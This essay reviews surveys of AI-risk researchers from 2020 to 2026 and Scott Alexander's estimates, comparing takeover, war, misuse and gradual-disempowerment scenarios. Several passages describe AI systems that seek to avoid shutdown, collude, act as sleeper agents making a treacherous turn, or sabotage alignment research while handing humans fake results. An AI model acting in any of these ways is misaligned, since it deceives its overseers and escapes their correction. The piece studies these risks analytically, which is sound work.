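Another reader pointed Alexander to a survey with much higher numbers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been among the most pessimistic groups in the field, had sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied between 3 and 26 May 2021. Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been. In one, the cause was humanity doing too little technical AI safety research, and in the other it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

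| | August 2020 survey | Bensinger: too little safety research | Bensinger: AI not doing what was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 30% | 40% |

Bensinger's second question leaves out war and most misuse. That alone should have made its median lower than that of the broad 2020 question, but the median was three times as high.

MIRI staff are part of the explanation. They were 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. But removing those five only lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Bensinger also left out everyone who gave no affiliation, in case some of them worked at MIRI too, and the median was still 26%.

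Bensinger's list also included OpenAI and DeepMind, which the 2020 team had not approached. The 2020 list had more small groups and more organisations for which advanced AI was one concern among several. People knew that Bensinger was running his survey, and some had just seen him argue on a forum that the risk was high. He warned that this might have influenced them.

The two surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger let people type in any number. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered 33 options, of which 14 were below 10% and only 2 were above 90%. The middle option was 20%, so someone who picked from around the middle to give a moderate answer would have chosen a number far below 50%. Bensinger thought such a list made low answers look more normal.

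The wording may also have affected the answers. "Existential catastrophe", which some respondents in 2020 may have read as extinction, sounds worse than a future with drastically less value, even though both are meant to describe roughly the same thing. Bensinger's phrase could be read much more broadly. One of his respondents gave 50% for the second question but pointed out that a literal reading might count worlds where nobody ever builds advanced AI, simply because their primitive systems can't deliver a wonderful future. On a narrower reading, this person's answer was more like 15%.

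It's unclear how much each of these differences contributed, and with 44 replies some of the gap may be noise. Low estimates were still common in Bensinger's survey. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Of the 19 respondents closest to that description, 11 (58%) did. Alexander could therefore have said that many researchers put the risk at 10% or less, but a typical figure for the whole field depended heavily on who was asked and how.

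### How far concern had diversified

Alexander's second takeaway was that some people still worried about superintelligence but that concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years". The best evidence for this is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for that scenario. But the figure doesn't show how far they lowered it, since a fall from 90% to 15% counts the same as one from 20% to 15%.

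Much of the change was also in how people expected a takeover to happen. The superintelligence scenario averaged only 16%, but the three takeover scenarios together still made up about half of the total. Another reader commented that all three had the same underlying cause, a powerful AI with the wrong values. On that view, many researchers had kept their original worry but had become less sure about how fast things would go and how many systems would be involved.

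Alexander's word "diversified" covers changes of view that have different practical consequences. Someone whose main worry shifts from superintelligence to the influence-seeking scenario will probably keep working on how to give AI the right goals, but will expect more warning signs and more time. If the worry shifts to war instead, that person has reason to work on something else altogether.

### No unified picture

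The survey supports the third takeaway best, because respondents disagreed widely. A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, notes that the scenarios came out about equally likely "even though individual researchers were opinionated".

The survey's scenarios came out about equally likely only because the researchers' differing opinions cancelled out. This is easy to miss in Alexander's post, where the main result is that "all the scenarios got about equal probabilities". One of his readers took this to mean that the survey contained no signal. The reader argued that if experts rate five very different scenarios about equally, the field must have learned nothing, and people should discount its other claims too. Disagreement among researchers is a different problem from having learned nothing, but it isn't much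 more reassuring, since they can't all be right.

A more sympathetic reader suggested that many people in the field have well-developed views on where the danger comes from but only weak views on how events will unfold. Someone can be confident that aligning AI is hard, and that companies will deploy it too early, with no idea whether the outcome will look more like Bostrom's story or Christiano's.

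If so, people who gave one takeover scenario a high probability should have tended to do the same for the other two. Clarke found only weak correlations between scenarios, but this isn't strong evidence against the idea, because a respondent who raises one answer has to lower others to keep the total at 100%. With six options that vary equally, this constraint alone would produce an average correlation of −0.2, which could easily offset a real tendency for the takeover scenarios' probabilities to rise together.

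### Why war and misuse did not rank higher

Alexander had expected practical scenarios, in which people do bad things with AI or because of it, to rank above speculative ones like superintelligence. He reasoned that even if the speculation is entirely correct, people "could kill us by doing bad stuff ..." the strange part of the future.

Going first does help a scenario, but not by much unless it is also likely to be fatal. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major war brought on by AI before any system is capable of a takeover, and that one such war in fifty does permanent, drastic damage. The chance of an existential catastrophe through war is then 0.6%. If the chance of a takeover in the worlds that remain is 5%, the results are:

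war: 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6%

takeover: 0.994 × 0.05 ≈ 5%

War comes before takeover and is six times as likely, but it accounts for only about 11% of the existential catastrophes. Coming first barely reduces the risk from takeover, because humanity is still around to face it 99.4% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the ranking reverses if one such war in five would be an existential catastrophe. But they show that respondents could think war was likely and still give it a low probability as the cause of the catastrophe, as long as they thought people would eventually recover.

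They could also have questioned whether war and misuse would come earlier. In Alexander's own example of misuse, smarter-than-human AIs invent superweapons for terrorists. A world with such AIs has already reached the strange part of the future, and their builders have to keep control of them before terrorists can use them.

One reader made a version of this argument using a 2015 essay by Alexander himself. In it, Alexander said that if Dr Evil got hold of superintelligent AI, he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because *anybody* controlling the first superintelligence was more than humanity had a right to expect. An expert who agrees with that won't rank misuse very high, since misuse requires someone to have solved the control problem first. The argument works well for a dictator with a superintelligence, but less well for a terrorist with a narrow system that is good at designing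 viruses and has no goals of its own. Alexander's intuition is probably strongest in cases like the terrorist's.

War and misuse also did better than his surprise suggests. Together they got about 26% of the probability, against 16% for superintelligence.

### Three objections from readers

Several readers thought the team had asked the wrong people. One wanted to hear from people who use AI for practical work such as translation or self-driving cars. In this reader's experience, they mostly worry that it "barely works at all". Others answered that these people know today's systems, while the scenarios are about future ones, and that nobody would have asked an average programmer in 1970 about computer viruses. Another replied that people tend to underestimate the harm their own work might do.

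The objection applies more to the 10% figure, which depends heavily on who answers, than to the comparison of scenarios. It could also affect the comparison, because people who deploy AI every day might know more than researchers about how organisations come to trust a bad measure, the subject of the easy-to-measure-goals scenario.

Another reader wasn't impressed that "other" came first, since something unlisted is almost always more likely than a few speculative favourites. That is a good rule for long lists of unlikely things, and if anything the respondents didn't follow it far enough, giving "other" only 25%. A survey in 2015, before most of the named alternatives became prominent, might have offered just superintelligence and "other", and judging by the 2020 averages, the right answer for "other" would have been 84%. So 25% looks rather low, unless people had suddenly stopped coming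 up with new scenarios.

The last objection was that superintelligence doesn't belong on the list. On this view, the other four scenarios describe what goes wrong, and superintelligence makes it fatal. For example, an AI that pursues a bad measure becomes a catastrophe rather than a nuisance when it is far more intelligent than humans. Others replied that the remaining scenarios could end badly without any superhuman AI, which is true of war at least. The survey's description avoids part of the problem because it specifies a single hostile system, not high intelligence in general. But respondents who expected very capable AI to make *every* scenario worse couldn't say so, and had to choose which scenario to credit.

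## Later surveys and Alexander's later estimates, 2021 to 2026

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett thought their results showed a need for more detail on the scenarios in the survey and a wider search for new ones.

### Sorting the takeover scenarios

One early answer, later in 2021, was a classification of seven takeover stories that researchers had already published. It separates them by speed, the number of AI systems that end up in control, and the type of misalignment.

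A system is outer misaligned if engineers train it towards the wrong goal and it pursues that goal. It is inner misaligned if it picks up some other goal during training. The police system that makes crimes harder to report is outer misaligned if its makers rewarded it for lowering the number of reported crimes and that became its goal. If its main goal is to avoid being switched off, and it lowers the number because that keeps it running, it is inner misaligned.

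| Story | Growth in AI capability | AI systems in control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence scenario | Sudden | One | Either |
| "Flash economy" | Sudden | Many | Outer |
| Easy-to-measure-goals scenario | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| "Production web" | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| Influence-seeking scenario | Gradual | Many | Inner |
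| "Soft takeoff" | Gradual | One | Either |

Three questions with two answers each make eight combinations. The takeover scenarios in the 2020 survey cover four of them, and the other stories add three more. The eighth, a sudden takeover by many inner-misaligned systems, has no story of its own.

The survey's list missed the scenario in the "soft takeoff" story by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In that story, AI spreads gradually through the economy, as in Christiano's essay, until one system buys more computing power, improves itself and pulls ahead of the rest. This ends like the superintelligence scenario but lacks the quick rise to power in the survey's description, so a respondent who expected it in 2020 would have had trouble recording it.

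In the "flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within months and each runs an industry. People get free housing and food in the first year, and by the second they can't manage without the machines. Eventually the systems use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need but the systems don't.

The three gradual, outer-misaligned stories differ in how well the systems' goals capture what people care about. In the easy-to-measure-goals scenario, the measures are good enough that life keeps looking fine, and the classification gives roughly even odds that the AIs leave some humans alone. In the "production web", also Critch's, the goal is to maximise output, and nothing in that goal protects people. The deadlier stories tend to leave people less time to act but give them more warning, because cruder goals cause more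 visible accidents along the way, such as a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned.

### Gradual disempowerment

All seven stories involve highly capable AI systems whose goals are bad for humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. For example, a government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, even if it would otherwise neglect them. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and voters have less to bargain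 with. Losses of human influence in one area then cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which also affect the economy. They argue that the process could become effectively irreversible, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

The newer account is closest to the easy-to-measure-goals scenario. Christiano explains why AI might chase bad measures, and Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why institutions that now work tolerably well for people might stop doing so. Much of their argument would apply even to AI that obeys its owners perfectly. For example, an employer who replaces a worker with an obedient machine no longer needs the worker's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference, whereas most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey had existed only as blog posts.

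In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without noticing and fighting back. People respond to what they think is happening, which is why a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a healthy bank. If enough of them come to believe that AI is taking their livelihoods and their say in politics, they may organise, and the trend may slow or reverse.

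The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it also moves some of the danger towards the war scenario. Jedlička expects resistance to bring serious social conflict, and suggests that the worst disruption might come from people's expectations of advanced AI before the AI itself arrives. Resistance also works best while the economy still needs the people who are resisting, because a general strike has little force if nobody needs the strikers' work.

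In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen, but finds no real case that AIs would collude against humans. He points out that societies hardly ever unite against a lone individual, even though that person would have almost no bargaining power if they did. He expects AIs in China and America to collude little with each other, and he expects checks and balances to last.

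Cowen is right that Kulveit and colleagues don't show that AIs would collude, but the mechanism they describe doesn't seem to require collusion. Firms that compete fiercely can each replace their own workers. Competition does protect individuals today, partly because rival firms want them as employees and customers, and the worry is that this demand will disappear. Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control, which is harder to answer. If nobody has ever steered cultural and economic change, it is unclear how much control humans could lose.

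### Safety specialists in 2026

None of the surveys below asked respondents to divide their probability among the 2020 scenarios, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of that question. The surveys do add information about the overall risk and which dangers people want to work on.

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey before the meeting. Of the later surveys, this one has the population closest to that of the 2021 survey. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

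It is tempting to set this beside the 10% from 2020 and conclude that worry more than doubled. The two questions were quite different, though:

| | August 2020 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 75 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations | 59 people attending a summit on existential risk |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
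| Cause | AI | Not specified |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 34% |

The 2026 deadline should have lowered the answers, and leaving the cause open should have raised them. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. The 2020 definition required a drastic loss of value, so some futures count in one survey but not the other.

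Bensinger's survey is the best reason for caution. It got medians of 20% and 30% only nine months after the 2020 survey, and the 25% from 2026 falls between them. Views may well have become more pessimistic since 2020, but different respondents and wording can produce a gap this large between surveys less than a year apart.

Asking the same question again is a better test, and the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers was repeated in 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was still 5%. Respondents were widely split, with 48% giving at least 10% and 25% giving zero. Because the old wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, the 2022 survey also added two questions that asked explicitly about human extinction. The median answers to these were 5% to 10%.

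The summit respondents also rated, from −2 to +2, whether people working on existential risk should put less or more effort into different areas. AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14, and the negative score came almost entirely from respondents who expected advanced AI after 2032.

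This may not show a shift towards the misuse scenario, because the question was about changes from current spending, and someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger can still believe that human takeover is more neglected. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen like-minded guests and then pointed them to memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The guest list is the larger problem, since it also affects the 25% figure.

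### Surveys of wider groups

Two recent surveys asked much broader groups about particular dangers. Answers varied widely in both, and the questions usually set the threshold for harm far below existential catastrophe.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. This tends to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Even so, when the experts each picked three top concerns from 24 risks, no risk attracted much more than a quarter of them:

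| Risk | Share naming it among their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

An even split would have given each risk 12.5%, so the top choice got only about twice that. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone build a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, much as the misuse and superintelligence scenarios could overlap in 2020.

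The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are not directly comparable with a median of 10% for existential catastrophe at any time. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament, with a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also warn against reading their figures as real-world frequencies.

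O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The 7.6% response rate includes every survey that someone started; the analysed responses came from about 4% of the people invited.

Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The team coded "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and some of those answers could describe the beginning of a takeover. At most about 7% of researchers named either existential risk or "alignment and control", since one answer could fall under both.

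O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they criticise earlier surveys for treating researchers as people who can forecast disasters. An open question lets respondents raise worries that nobody thought to list, but it can't show how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and widespread misinformation at 95% may well name misinformation, and that 5% would still be consistent with the medians in the older surveys. The result is evidence against the idea that the scenarios of 2020 preoccupied the whole field, since most AI researchers who answered four years later named other concerns.

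### Alexander's estimates in 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 Alexander put his own estimate of the risk at "around 33%" in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He thought it very plausible that AI would kill everyone, but more likely that people would survive, at least for a while. He also wrote that the average person working in AI alignment put the risk at about 30%. In 2021 he had written that most of the field put it at about 10%.

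Alexander described a race between an AI that could invent and use a superweapon by itself while humans tried to stop it, and earlier AIs, perhaps as clever as the greatest human scientists, that had all the computing power and help people could give them. He expected the AIs helping humans to be ready first. He thought the main danger was that some of them might be "sleeper agents", waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn. If so, an AI asked to solve alignment might give a convincing but wrong answer.

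Alexander set out much more detailed views in *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026. He defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans. If companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encouraged, he would put the chance at 50%.

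If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees "an additional 30% chance" that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or an extinction-level bioweapon or nuclear war might come first. Because the sentence starts with "if", the natural reading is that the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases:

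0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

"Additional" could also mean that he is adding 30 percentage points to the first 20, for a total of 50%. He never gives a total, and his other numbers don't show which reading is right. He puts a 40% chance on a world in 2100 that looks like utopia to its inhabitants, which is consistent with either figure.

Alexander uses "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI disaster, only for his 20% estimate. On either reading, his probability of something the 2020 survey would count as an existential catastrophe is at least twice as high, so comparing his 20% with that survey's 10% leaves out at least half of the risk he sees. It is fairer to compare the 20% with his 33% from 2023, since both figures are mainly about AI killing people, but he said in 2023 that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

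Alexander's 20% is rounded. He gives a 40% chance that America and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, and notes that this might seem to lower his estimate to 12%. He rejects the lower figure, partly because a pause is more likely in worlds that were going to go well anyway, and partly because it might only delay the danger. His estimate is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it after accounting for the chance of one. He admits that he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

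On the conditional reading, AIs that want to eliminate humanity make up 45% of his total (0.20 out of 0.44), and everything else makes up 55%. The 45% is close to the share for takeover in the 2020 survey, about 49%, but the categories differ. Takeover in 2020 included futures in which people survive without control, and Alexander puts partly misaligned AI in the 55%. Counting those cases as misaligned AI would raise its share above 45%, by an amount he doesn't give, and leave less than 55% for regimes, bioweapons and nuclear war together.

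### His reasons

Alexander worries less about coups than many of the summit respondents did. He argues that a chief executive who wanted the company's AI to serve his or her own ambitions would need help from members of the alignment team and from security staff whose job is to notice tampering. He compares this to a hospital boss getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup more frightening, but thinks that Americans, at least, would have many chances to discover and prevent it.

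The comparison works as long as the conspiracy needs people. It becomes weaker if AI takes over the security and engineering jobs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of dependence on human cooperation to disappear. Alexander adds that even a successful dictator would probably let most people live well, because someone with great wealth and complete security has no motive for brutality except sadism. That is a reason to expect less misery, but people who live comfortably and can never again choose their rulers may still have lost much of their potential. Alexander also expects most people to end up among the stars, beyond the dictator's reach, which assumes that they are allowed to leave without AI loyal to the dictator on board.

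Alexander expects companies to train their closed models heavily against helping to make bioweapons. He thinks governments will ban open models, which anyone can download and alter, after a first serious scare, unless cost has already put dangerous ones out of reach. But he gives only a 50% chance that, before the point of no return, an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as 9/11 did. If a ban requires a scare that large, he is relying on cost to keep dangerous open models out of reach in the other half of cases. His concern about nuclear war is still the pre-emptive strike he described in 2021.

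His case on alignment develops the race he described in 2023. He imagines the least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem. It might be no smarter than the best human researchers, because companies could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries of work. If it arrives before the point of no return, it can make later systems safe. He finds today's language models encouraging because they seem friendly, already understand human values well, and can use that understanding to judge and train other models. He also cites research in which pushing a model towards one kind of bad behaviour made it worse in many other ways, and he hopes that pushing a model towards good behaviour has equally broad effects.

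A misaligned AI might still do poor alignment research on purpose. Alexander answers that it would want its own successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good research in secret while giving humans a fake version. He thinks people could plausibly catch this by examining the system's internal workings, or by offering rival AIs a reward for the real results. But an AI that is content to delay can also sabotage the work without solving anything for itself. Alexander concedes that most of the smartest alignment researchers are more pessimistic than he is, and that his optimism probably comes from not understanding the techniques well enough to see their flaws. He stays at 20% because he gives those specialists about the same weight as the more relaxed views of ordinary AI experts, the public and common sense.
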